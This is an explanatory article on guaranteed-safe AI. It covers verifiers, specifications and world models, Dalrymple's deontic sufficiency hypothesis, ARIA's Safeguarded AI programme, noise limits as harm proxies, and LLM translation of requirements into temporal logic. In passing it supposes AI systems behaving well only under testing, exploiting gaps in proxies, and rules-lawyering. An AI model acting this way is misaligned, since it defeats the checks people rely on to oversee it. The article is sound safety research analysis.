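# Physical and measurable stand-ins for harm in guaranteed-safe AI

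## How guaranteed-safe AI works and where harm enters

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a quantitative estimate, backed by a proof or similar evidence, of how likely it is to cause an unacceptable effect. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the family in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The designs differ in detail, but all of them combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

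Harm is the obvious thing for a safety specification to forbid, but it is hard to define mathematically. Several proposals therefore substitute measurable physical quantities, such as the force of a blow to a body, the concentration of a pollutant in a river or the state of a power grid.

Guaranteed-safe AI takes its inspiration from civil engineering. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of the position paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann says that in the 1870s roughly a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers today can calculate that a particular bridge has a very small chance of failing under a particular load. AI developers mostly cannot do this for their systems. They test a system on many examples and fix the failures they find, but no set of tests covers every situation, a system might behave well only during testing, and a powerful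 system may itself create conditions that nobody tested.

### From a proposed action to a verified one

The AI system is separate from the three parts and can be any capable system, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. It proposes an action or a plan, and the verifier lets the proposal through only if the chance of a violation, according to the world model, is below an agreed level. Ammann compares requiring every action to pass this check with older ideas for "boxing" an AI, which restricted the channels through which it could act.

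The world model in this arrangement is part of the gate, and people must be able to inspect it. Researchers also use the phrase for an AI system's own internal picture of its surroundings, as Zou (2026) does in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A guaranteed-safe design does not need access to that internal picture.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, gives the example of a self-driving car. A neural network trained on driving data takes in camera views, a position and a destination, and outputs commands to accelerate, brake or steer. The world model is a Newtonian physics model that represents the objects around the car, what kind each appears to be, and how each is moving. The specification sets an upper limit on sudden changes in momentum, both for the car and for anything it might hit, perhaps with stricter limits for passengers' comfort. When the network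 proposes a command, the verifier simulates it in the world model for a few time steps. If every quantity stays within its limit, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, it slows down or pulls over.

A single simulated run does not meet the proposals' requirements, however, because the pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay put, and the road may be wetter than it looks. A guarantee has to cover every course of events the world model allows, or bound the combined probability of the bad ones.

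Much therefore depends on the world model, and critics have challenged it first. Andrew Dickson, in an essay on the limits of formal verification, objected that such proofs apply only to a simplified picture of the world. He noted that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, replies that the model may be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, a model that only puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees does not predict the temperature, but if it is right, it is enough to prove that nothing that needs 50 degrees will happen. This is called sound over-approximation, which means that the model allows for everything that can really happen and also for some things that cannot.

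That is a good answer when engineers have reason to believe their model errs on the side of caution, but it helps less in fields that nobody understands well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models as a research goal and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

Verifiers, for their part, can deliver guarantees of different strength. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives examples:

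- A yes-or-no proof settles a claim such as "subsystem A and subsystem B never operate at the same time".
- A proof of a sound bound establishes that a probability lies below some figure, for instance that there is at most a 1% chance of a component exceeding 15°C while it operates.
- A proof of convergence establishes only that an estimate would approach a correct bound given enough computation. At any particular moment the estimate may still be overlooking a way for things to go wrong.

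Most designs add a safeguard in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. A related design also reduces what the specification has to cover. The verifier checks only that the advanced controller keeps the system in a condition from which a cautious backup controller could still recover it, which is often easier to prove than long-term safety. Someone still has to define the safe conditions that the backup returns the system to.

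### The formal definition

Appendix B of the position paper makes the idea of a specification exact. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the AI system does in each situation, and let W be a world model. A specification φ is a function that takes the two together and returns a number between 0 and 1:

φ(π, W) ∈ [0, 1]

A value of 1 means that the policy fully satisfies the specification in that world model. In the temperature example, one can read φ(π, W) as the probability, according to W, that the component stays at or below 15°C under policy π. The verifier must then prove that this probability is at least 0.99.

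The definition includes both the policy and the world model because most of the effects people worry about are outcomes, which depend on more than what the system does. Whether a command to turn the wheel ten degrees is safe depends on where the car is and who is standing nearby. The same policy can therefore score 0.999 in one world model and 0.6 in another. The formula doesn't include the AI system's intentions, so a malicious system gets the same score as a benevolent one if both follow the same policy in the same world model.

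Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy them completely. Many familiar objectives, such as profit or the number of goods delivered, have no maximum, so a proof could never establish that a system had met them in full. A powerful optimiser pursuing one of them would also always have a reason to acquire more resources and raise its score further. "Keep the force on any person below this limit" is bounded, because once the force is certain to stay below the limit, the system can do nothing more to satisfy the specification.

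Even though a probability cannot exceed 1, a system told to maximise it might go to great lengths to move from 0.9999 to 0.99999. This is one reason to agree on a sufficient level in advance and stop there. Ammann describes the division of labour to The Cognitive Revolution in roughly these terms: people first specify what they really do not want to happen, and a powerful optimiser then finds the best way to do its job, such as balancing the grid, within those constraints.

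### Why harm is the difficult part

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this architecture through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. In the May 2026 revision of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that a specification might, for example, contain an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. Mathematicians have methods for handling upper bounds, probabilities and comparisons between action and inaction, but "harmful" is still an ordinary English word without a mathematical definition.

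Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate. A broken arm is a harm and a light touch on the sleeve is not, but people disagree about where harm begins among the bruises, frights and insults in between. Their position paper points to a formal definition of harm in terms of causes and alternatives, though using that definition requires a judgment about which alternative counts. They say that one can often find measurable proxies for practical purposes, but warn that a proxy may stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

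A proxy is a quantity that stands in for harm and is easier to define and measure. A threshold is the value of the proxy beyond which the specification counts as violated. In the car example, the proxy is the acceleration of a human body, and the threshold is the maximum the engineers choose. The accepted risk is a separate number that sets how often, or with what probability, the system may cross the threshold.

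Proxies can fail by forbidding too much or too little. Ben Goldhaber, the other co-author on the podcast, mentions the double yellow line in the middle of an American road. A rule against crossing it is easy to check and nearly always right, but it forbids too much when a person steps into the lane and swerving across the line is the safest response. An acceleration limit on its own forbids too little, because a car can roll gently into a lake without exceeding it.

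A proof of safety needs a sufficient condition, one that rules out the harm whenever it holds, even if it also forbids harmless things. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. Predicting how ill a virus will make somebody would require simulating a human body in impossible detail. But the author argues that to show the virus cannot infect people at all, it would be enough to pair each protein it codes for with each protein on the outer membrane of human cells and establish that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the author concedes that the full scheme is beyond present capabilities. Still, the trade is the right kind for a guarantee because it gives up some benefits in return for certainty about one harm. Dalrymple goes much further with what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, the claim that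 keeping a humanly understandable set of features within bounds would make existential safety highly probable.

Some people doubt that writing such conditions down is the best use of effort. Labenz suggests that a language model trained to have good character may already behave more ethically than any rule people could encode would require. Ammann agrees that such training is valuable for systems that talk to people all day, but thinks it provides the wrong sort of assurance for a system that controls a dam or a nuclear plant, because nobody can predict quantitatively how the system will behave in circumstances unlike its training. Goldhaber says he does not know whether world models or specifications will prove the tighter constraint, and he wonders whether anyone can formally encode what it means for an AI system to harm a human.

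*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification only has to mark which states are acceptable for a particular system to enter, rather than capture human preferences as a whole. This smaller task may be manageable for an electrical grid, but the author thinks it is not for a chatbot, because language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

### How complete a specification can be

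Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale from 0, where developers use none, to 7, and the goal is to reach level 6. Specifications built from physical proxies mostly belong at level 3, because experts write them by hand and they cover a limited set of dangers. The car's acceleration limit and the 15°C ceiling are both examples.

Closing that gap will require much larger specifications than a few engineers can write and check unaided. Proponents expect AI to help, for example by searching a draft for contradictions or finding a surprising case that the draft permits but its writers would not. People would then decide what to change. Ammann plans tools for this, and notes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that humans still have to audit.

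The verifier is rated on a separate scale from the specification, and the two scales are easy to confuse. An excellent proof that a system meets a level 3 specification gives a strong guarantee, but only for the narrow set of dangers the specification covers. Improving the proof will not extend the guarantee to a danger the specification omits.

### Bodies, surroundings and infrastructure

The proxies fall into three groups. Bodily proxies limit what can physically happen to a person, using quantities such as force, speed and distance. Environmental proxies keep conditions such as temperature or chemical concentration within a range that people and other living things can tolerate. Infrastructure proxies track whether the systems people depend on, such as power and water, keep working.

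The last family already has a substantial test case. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project to write safety specifications for AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Great Britain's grid. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the wider programme will no longer aim narrowly at controlling physical systems, and names a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as his leading idea for a first demonstration. By May 2026, Ammann thought early international agreement to put powerful AI behind such gates was less likely than before. Neither change makes the specifications easier to write, and a firewall's designers also have to decide what it must keep out.

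Ammann acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and about whose preferences give way when they conflict. A reader of any list of physical limits should therefore ask how much of what people mean by harm it misses and what values its authors have written into it.

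## The claim that a short list of conditions is enough for safety

Any list of physical limits leaves out most of what people care about. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that such a list can still prevent the worst outcomes, even though nobody has written down what makes a life or a society good. "Deontic" refers to what an agent may, must or must not do.

### The Open Agency Architecture

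Dalrymple put the hypothesis forward in December 2022 as part of a plan he called the Open Agency Architecture. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", the stretch of time in which somebody might build an AI that destroys humanity, without creating a worse danger of its own. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explained the plan in April 2023, and Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" online, proofread their account. They divide it into four steps:

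1. People and very capable language models build the world model and write a list of conditions for the system to respect.
2. Developers train a system inside that model. A model checker, which is a program that searches a model's possible histories for violations, then proves how likely the resulting policy is to meet the conditions.
3. Researchers examine the policy by other means, for example by studying its inner workings or trying to make it fail.
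4. The system goes to work in the real world, where it sets tasks for narrower AI systems and monitors them.

The name and many of the ideas come from the researcher Eric Drexler. Because many people and systems share the work, the whole is more like an international organisation than a single agent.

The plan depends on several assumptions. The world model has to be accurate enough, which Dalrymple called the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, and proofs have to be feasible for a system of that size. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a short list of conditions is enough for safety. If it is false, people would still be in danger even if the model and the proof were perfect.

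### What the hypothesis states

A trajectory, in this setting, is one possible history of the world model, written as a sequence of states and actions. Dalrymple considers only finite trajectories, which cover a limited stretch of time. A feature gives each trajectory τ a number that is never above 0:

fᵢ(τ) ∈ (−∞, 0]

Suppose one feature subtracts 1 for each day that each person goes without drinking water. A history in which 100 people lack water for three days scores −300. The highest possible score is 0, when everyone always has water, so extra reservoirs cannot raise it.

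The hypothesis is that a set of such features exists, that humans can understand them, and that they meet two requirements:

- People can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable whenever all the features are near 0. Existential safety means that humanity avoids extinction and other disasters from which it could never recover.
- It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0 using technology that present science puts within reach.

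The ceiling at 0 makes the specification bounded and prevents a dangerous kind of trade-off. If the system added up scores that had no ceiling, a large surplus of electricity might compensate for a poisoned river. Here every feature has to be near 0, so a surplus in one cannot make up for harm in another.

Dalrymple proposed one exception, for an initial period in which the system is building planetary-scale infrastructure. During that period, only the difference made by the system's own actions would affect the score. Some people will already lack water when the system starts work, and no system could change that the same day.

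### Between all of ethics and bare survival

Dalrymple located the condition he was looking for, which he labelled Q, in the middle of a chain:

All principles humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

The left-hand end is his shorthand for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. An arrow means that whatever satisfies the condition on its left also satisfies the one on its right. So a history that satisfies every principle on the left also satisfies Q, and in any history that satisfies Q, not everyone dies.

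Q lies strictly between the two ends if neither implication also holds in reverse. Some histories that satisfy Q must be ones humanity would reject on reflection. Otherwise, writing Q down would be as hard as solving ethics. Other histories must violate Q even though people survive, and a war that kills a tenth of the population is an obvious candidate. Dalrymple called the distance between the ends a "vast moral gulf" and thought it plausible that some natural property lies inside it, largely because of recent attempts to define the boundaries of persons and other agents mathematically.

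An example that Kolly and Segerie take from Dalrymple shows how much Q would leave out. A list based on such boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not from dying of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the person's boundary.

The left-hand arrow requires that Q never forbid anything a fully ethical world would contain. A strict limit on physical contact, for instance, would violate this requirement if people on reflection wanted paramedics to be able to treat someone who is unconscious. The right-hand end, "Don't kill everyone", is weaker than the hypothesis because it allows a permanent tyranny over the survivors, which most definitions of existential safety exclude. A property that implied only the right-hand end would therefore fit the chain without meeting the hypothesis's requirements.

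### Four claims and what would refute them

The hypothesis combines four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The first is that the features exist in the vocabulary of a world model that people can build. This would fail if two histories matched on every feature definable in that vocabulary, but only one ended in catastrophe. Physical destruction is unlikely to produce such a pair, since it leaves traces in bodies and buildings. A gradual loss of people's power to govern themselves might, because people's bodies, power grids and rivers could all stay in good condition throughout.

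People must also be able to understand the features. Researchers could gather evidence on this fairly inexpensively by planting serious omissions in draft specifications and seeing whether experts find them. The claim would be doubtful if reviewers regularly approved lists with a fatal gap, or if every adequate list turned out to depend on concepts that only a machine could handle.

The third claim is that the list is sufficient. Dalrymple asks only for a high probability of safety, so refuting the claim would take a realistic way for all the features to stay near 0 while a catastrophe happens, not just a single strange counterexample. What counts as realistic depends on what is choosing the actions. An outcome that would almost never happen by accident can become likely when a powerful optimiser is searching for plans and the list does not rule it out. The Open Agency Architecture included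 a partial test, in which language models were to look for extreme situations where every condition holds but people are unhappy, so that the writers could amend the list.

The last claim is that a system can satisfy all the features together. Two reasonable conditions may conflict, as when stopping an epidemic would require confining people who have done nothing wrong. Kolly and Segerie expect conflicts most of the time. Under the plan, a program would calculate how well each candidate policy serves each group of stakeholders and then choose a compromise. This would select a policy without showing that any policy brings every feature to 0. The hypothesis does not cover a compromise that leaves several features well below 0.

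Dalrymple believed that if any of the plan's hypotheses failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, so the project would flop rather than cause a catastrophe. This is convincing for joint satisfiability, because if the conditions could not all be met together, the search would find no policy. It is much less convincing for sufficiency, because the model checker will not detect a danger that the list omits. The verifier does not check the step from "all features are near 0" to "humanity is safe", so people have to judge that step themselves.

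### Ruling out the worst for a few weeks

Dalrymple said the aim was to "de-pessimize", which means only avoiding the worst outcomes rather than looking for the best one. The system's specification would describe the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give humanity time to work on the much harder problem of what it ultimately wants.

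Dalrymple presented this as a stopgap, justified by short timelines and slow theoretical progress, and thought that something more ambitious would be necessary in the long run. When one critic complained that such plans avoid the central problem of alignment, he agreed, provided that the central problem means building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, as a stopgap until a better solution was available. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing by limiting the volume, which requires no understanding of music. Kolly and Segerie add that the system would have great influence over the world in the meantime, and that relying on a partial list for decades could be risky.

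It is more plausible that a short list is enough when each run is short, because slow harms have less time to build up and people can correct the list before the next run. The plan enforced the time limit through training, by making a system's reward turn negative if it kept going past its deadline. The deadline might be a week for the main system and a minute for the narrow ones. Dalrymple described this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, since it stops the system at a time fixed in advance and gives nobody the power to stop it earlier.

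But the effects of a few weeks' work can last much longer than the work. If the features cover 21 days, a plan that leaves a fault in the water system that causes a disaster in the third year will score 0 on all of them. The list would need conditions on the state of the world at the end of the period, for example that people can still take over the infrastructure and run it. Those conditions require some of the long-term prediction that the short period was supposed to avoid.

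The period also may not be short. In a sceptical review published beneath the account by Kolly and Segerie, the reviewer pointed out that the plan offers no safe way to automate safety research. He therefore took the plan to be a stable end state, in which case the list would have to hold for a very long time. He also doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run even a provably safe robot factory, which he regarded as a minimum for the plan to be useful.

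### Objections to a finite list

Some critics argue that any finite list of prohibitions permits some dystopia. One critic imagines an AI that takes over the whole economy and waits until people have forgotten how to run it. The AI then stops maintaining the machines, and people starve even though it never physically attacked anyone.

One reply is that the AI has broken an agreement to support people, and that breaking an agreement is a kind of theft. This works only if there was an agreement and the specification defines what counts as one. Dalrymple's description of the list suggests a better answer. He wanted it to limit the most important bad things and secure a minimum of good ones, such as access to enough resources for people to maintain at least their previous standard of living. A list with that minimum forbids the AI from suddenly ending its support within the period covered. It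 does not forbid the years of growing dependence beforehand, when everyone is well fed.

The objection is therefore strongest against a list that has to last. Dalrymple was prepared to accept a bad month that people can reverse, as his chain allows for histories that humanity would reject, but one that left nobody able to change course would defeat the purpose of buying time.

Another objection is that people would have to use informal judgment to decide whether a specification is any good, so the AI might as well refer to that judgment directly. People do not have a formal statement of their wishes in their heads, and they are poor at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replied that informal judgment is unreliable. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and they answer the same question differently when it is presented differently. He also argued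 that the law has done a great deal to reduce what is definitely bad by drawing increasingly formal lines around it.

The comparison with law is fair, but it also supports the critics. A judge interpreting a statute can notice that a case fits its words but not its purpose, while a verifier has no such discretion. Dalrymple's reply is a good reason to write conditions down, but it does not show that people can tell when the written conditions are complete, and the second of the four claims depends on that.

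In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an advanced AI governed by a standard version of deontology need not be especially safe, even though many deontological theories strongly prohibit harming people. These theories judge actions by rules and duties and not only by results. The versions he considers include views on which causing harm is harder to justify than failing to provide a benefit, and views that require people's consent. He argues that behaviour can be moral but unsafe, or safe but immoral, and that safety should come first where the two conflict.

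A system could meet a short list of conditions and still be unsafe. For example, an absolute rule against causing harm may not require the system to stop a harm that someone else has started. If a rule requires consent, the system might do nothing in an emergency because it cannot ask everyone affected.

Most of this criticism does not apply to Dalrymple's hypothesis, despite the word "deontic". He does not propose to give an AI a moral theory. His features score whole histories of the world, so a disaster that the system merely allows lowers the score as much as one it causes. D'Alessandro's preference for safety over morality is also close to Dalrymple's. The exception for the initial period is more vulnerable to the criticism, because only the system's own effects count during that time. The specification then has the same structure as a duty not to do harm, and the system could allow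 a catastrophe without lowering its score.

In an online discussion of the argument, D'Alessandro agreed with a commenter that powerful AI systems would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", or following the letter of a rule against its purpose. Dalrymple's defence is that model checking tests what a policy does, regardless of why it does it. But a system can still do anything harmful that the list of conditions does not forbid, so this defence depends on the list being sufficient for safety.

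### What became of it at ARIA

Dalrymple took the main ideas to ARIA, which published the first Safeguarded AI thesis in February 2024. A month later he called his 2022 draft largely outdated and stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, although he still regarded the new programme as an example of an open agency architecture. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis does not appear by name in the main text of the 2024 thesis or in the 2026 revision.

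In the 2024 version, which Dalrymple wrote and Ammann has since replaced, the programme promised only a demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The problems had to be ones that scientists already understood in principle and could predict. Guarantees would cover a finite period, and a typical specification would limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI controller did nothing.

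That specification departs from the original hypothesis. Counting only the system's own effects was a temporary exception in 2022, but by 2024 it had become the standard example of a specification. A controller that meets such a condition perfectly does nothing about dangers from other sources, so it cannot make humanity safe on its own.

Dalrymple's route to world-scale safety was what he called an aspirational theory of change. If successful demonstrations convinced scientists around the world that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only in that form. Such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a simple game-theoretic model of when this agreement would be stable. In the model, the whole effort would have to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of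 the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He estimated that people currently expected 30 years and 3%. These figures were assumptions, not measurements, but they show how much more would have to happen after a success such as a safer power grid to make the world safer.

ARIA began to abandon that route in November 2025. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. Many of the abilities he had meant to pay for now seemed likely to be developed without ARIA's money.

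ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. It had originally aimed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper on one system offers limited protection if anyone can use a dangerous model that doesn't have one.

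Before the pivot, ARIA named Dalrymple as Programme Director and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director. Dalrymple has since become a Technical Advisor. His successor, Ammann, had helped run the programme since before its launch.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs and replaces the hoped-for agreement with a broader goal of making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The £59 million programme is due to end in late 2027.

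So ARIA no longer expects its demonstrations to lead, through international agreement, to a world in which powerful AI operates only behind verified gates. It did not move from a world-scale specification to small ones, because the specifications it planned to demonstrate were already small in 2024. The new thesis also keeps some of the old ambition. Ammann hopes that specifications will come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is similar to the left-hand end of Dalrymple's chain, though she applies it to particular systems.

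ARIA says it made the changes because AI is progressing quickly and the prospects for agreement are poor. Neither reason is evidence against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, and the current work is not designed to test it. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A proof that an operating system keeps two programs out of each other's memory would be equally valuable whether or not a list of features could guarantee humanity's survival.

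## How a harm becomes a condition that a proof can check

Each item on a list like Dalrymple's starts as a worry about people and has to be restated in numbers before a verifier can check it. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple's comparison with hearing included a suggestion to keep the sound pressure level below 80 decibels. A verifier could check that limit without knowing what kind of sound it was measuring.

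Getting from "nobody should go deaf" to a condition of this kind takes several steps:

1. The harm is deafness.
2. Deafness becomes a measurable change in the body, a loss of sensitivity to certain pitches.
3. The bodily change becomes a physical quantity outside the body, sound pressure over time.
4. The quantity gets a threshold.
5. The threshold goes into a logical formula.
6. A sensor reports the quantity while the system is running.

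Noise is a good case for following these steps because American regulators have worked on it since the 1950s and have published their reasoning.

### From deafness to decibels

An audiologist tests hearing by playing pure tones and recording the faintest one each ear can detect. *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counts workers as impaired when their average result for both ears, at four pitches between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, is more than 25 decibels worse than a reference level. This cut-off is called the fence.

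An earlier version of the fence left out 4,000 hertz, although hearing at that pitch is sensitive to noise and helps people follow speech in noisy places. Someone could therefore lose much useful hearing and still count as unimpaired. NIOSH also excluded hearing loss from causes other than noise, so a system that met the noise limit could still deafen someone with a toxic chemical.

The next step, from hearing loss to sound, depends on evidence about what noise does to people. NIOSH used surveys of American workers from 1968 to 1971, which produced more than 4,000 hearing tests. The researchers excluded people whose past noise exposure they could not determine or whose medical history suggested another cause of hearing loss. That left 1,172 tests, 380 of them from workers without noisy jobs. Later data were less useful because so many workers had begun wearing ear protection that it was hard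 to relate workplace noise to hearing damage.

From these tests NIOSH estimated the excess risk, meaning the percentage of noise-exposed workers with impaired hearing minus the percentage who would have had it anyway. Over a 40-year working life, the excess risk is about 8% at an average of 85 dBA and about 25% at 90 dBA. (The "A" means that the meter weights different pitches roughly as the ear does.)

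These estimates have wide confidence intervals. For 60-year-olds with more than ten years of exposure, NIOSH's 95% interval at 85 dBA is 2.3% to 16.6%. At 80 dBA the estimate is 1.3%, with an interval from almost zero to 6.8%, and the analysts warned that they had too little data below 85 dBA to define the risk well. In 1972, NIOSH estimated the excess risk at 85 dBA to be 16%, using a different statistical model and the older fence.

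Someone then has to choose a threshold, which requires a value judgment about how much risk to accept. NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 dBA, averaged over an eight-hour day. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace rules, set its limit at 90 dBA. Both limits leave some risk. If a factory stayed at an average of 85 dBA, a verifier could prove that it met the NIOSH limit, but about eight more workers in every hundred would still end up with impaired hearing than if they had worked somewhere quiet.

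### A threshold that depends on time

Damage depends on how long a noise lasts as well as how loud it is, so the limit has to combine the two. For a level of L dBA, NIOSH's rule is:

allowed hours = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3)

NIOSH's limit is eight hours a day at 85 dBA, and every extra 3 decibels halves the allowed time. An increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, and the rule assumes that equal amounts of energy do equal damage however they are spread over the day. A level of 100 dBA is 15 decibels above the 85 dBA limit, so the eight hours are halved five times, to 15 minutes. OSHA's rule starts from eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 decibels, so it allows two hours at 100 dBA, eight times as long as NIOSH's.

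| Level | Time to reach the NIOSH limit | Time to reach the OSHA limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA | 2 hours 31 minutes | 8 hours |
| 95 dBA | 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 dBA | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 105 dBA | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 110 dBA | 1.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

OSHA's more lenient rule assumes that noise at work comes with breaks, during which the ears partly recover, but it also applies to continuous noise. NIOSH itself recommended the 5-decibel rate in 1972 and changed its mind after reviewing later studies. It traces the rate to repeated simplifications of a complicated set of criteria whose assumptions researchers had never validated. Even a mathematically perfect proof that a workplace complies with OSHA's rule would inherit these assumptions and simplifications.

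When the noise level changes during the day, the fractions of the daily dose add up. Four hours at 85 dBA use half the dose, and seven and a half minutes at 100 dBA use the other half.

At 80 dBA the formula allows 25 hours and 24 minutes of exposure, so someone who listened for 24 hours would use about 94% of the daily dose. A constant cap of 80 dBA is therefore a sufficient condition for staying within NIOSH's limit, and checking it requires no clock or record of past exposure. But the cap also forbids some harmless exposures, such as ten seconds at 90 dBA.

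It is less clear that the cap makes hearing safe for life. If equal sound energy causes equal damage, 24 hours at 80 dBA is equivalent to eight hours at almost 85 dBA, where the long-term excess risk is about 8%. But that calculation applies the rule well beyond the eight-hour shifts it came from, and NIOSH cites an experiment in which 24-hour exposures below 75 to 80 dBA caused no hearing loss, even temporarily. Dalrymple also wanted conditions that would hold for a few weeks, while the 8% risk builds up over decades. A limit of 80 decibels looks sensible for his purpose, but it would need more evidence if people were going to rely on it permanently.

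Sudden noises such as gunshots have a separate ceiling of 140 decibels. NIOSH quotes a researcher who called this number "little more than a guess when it was first proposed". Later support came from data on chinchillas, whose critical level lies between 119 and 125 decibels. Adding 20 decibels for the difference between chinchillas and people gives 139 to 145. The guess may well have been good, but a formula containing "140" would look equally exact if it were bad.

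### Writing the limit as a formula

Temporal logic is a formal language for saying when something must be true. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use three of its operators: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". A formula describes a sequence of states, such as the state of a pair of headphones at each minute. Dalrymple's cap becomes:

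G (level ≤ 80)

In words, the level is at or below 80 decibels at every step from now on. A single louder minute makes the formula false.

NIOSH's rule is slightly harder to express because the model has to keep a running total. Each minute at 85 dBA adds about 0.2 points and each minute at 100 dBA adds about 6.7, with a daily limit of 100 points. The formula, G (dose < 100), looks as simple as the cap, but much of its meaning depends on how "dose" is defined. If the total resets at midnight, a person could hear 14 minutes of 100 dBA just before midnight and another 14 just after, and the formula would still be true.

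An "always" formula is often too strict for a world with chance in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that specifications could use probabilistic computation tree logic, which puts limits on how likely an event is. For an eight-hour shift divided into minutes, a specification might be:

P≤0.01 [ F≤480 (dose ≥ 100) ]

This means the probability of reaching the limit within the next 480 minutes is at most 1%. More generally, the probability of exceeding the limit within time T is at most p.

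p and T only make sense together. Suppose a dangerous noise has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any minute, independent of the other minutes. The chance of at least one in a single shift is about 0.05%. Over 40 years of 250 shifts each, it is about 99%.

The position of the probability in the sentence also matters. "There is a 99% chance that every minute will be quiet" is a stronger requirement than "Every minute has a 99% chance of being quiet," which allows an average of almost five loud minutes per shift. At 110 dBA, a minute and a half is enough to reach NIOSH's limit. The wording is so similar that an engineer could easily write one requirement while meaning the other.

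The p in the formula does not include the excess risk from the previous steps either. It limits only how often the dose exceeds the threshold, so a certificate with p = 0.01 does not mean "99% safe for hearing". People who spend their working lives at the threshold without exceeding it still face the 8% excess risk.

### Letting a language model write the formula

People usually state safety requirements in ordinary language, and few of them can write temporal logic. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can translate the requirements into logic, and older models did it badly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a test on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote a formula with the right meaning for 49 of them and got the other 56% wrong.

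One of its mistakes concerned the word "unless". The requirement meant that a navigation system should use a certain weighted average until some condition occurred, but the model treated "unless" as a plain "not". The same word can cause the opposite mistake in a rule about headphones, such as "keep the level at or below 80 unless an alarm is sounding". This should become:

G (no alarm → level ≤ 80)

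The arrow means "if … then". The cap applies whenever there is no alarm, including after an alarm has ended. A translator that had learned to turn "unless" into "until" would write (level ≤ 80) U alarm. That version permanently drops the cap after the first alarm. Under the standard definition of "until", it also requires an alarm to sound eventually, so headphones that always stayed within the cap would still violate it if no alarm ever sounded.

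Newcomb and Ochoa cite a system called NL2CTL for computation tree logic, the non-probabilistic relative of the language in the 1% example. Its developers trained a language model specially for the task, and the model reached 46.4% accuracy. A general model given only instructions and a few examples reached 2%.

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six more recent models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They ran each model five times per requirement and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for drafting specifications, even without special training. But 15 requirements are too few to estimate a reliable error rate for safety work, and the study deliberately mixed easy cases with very hard ones.

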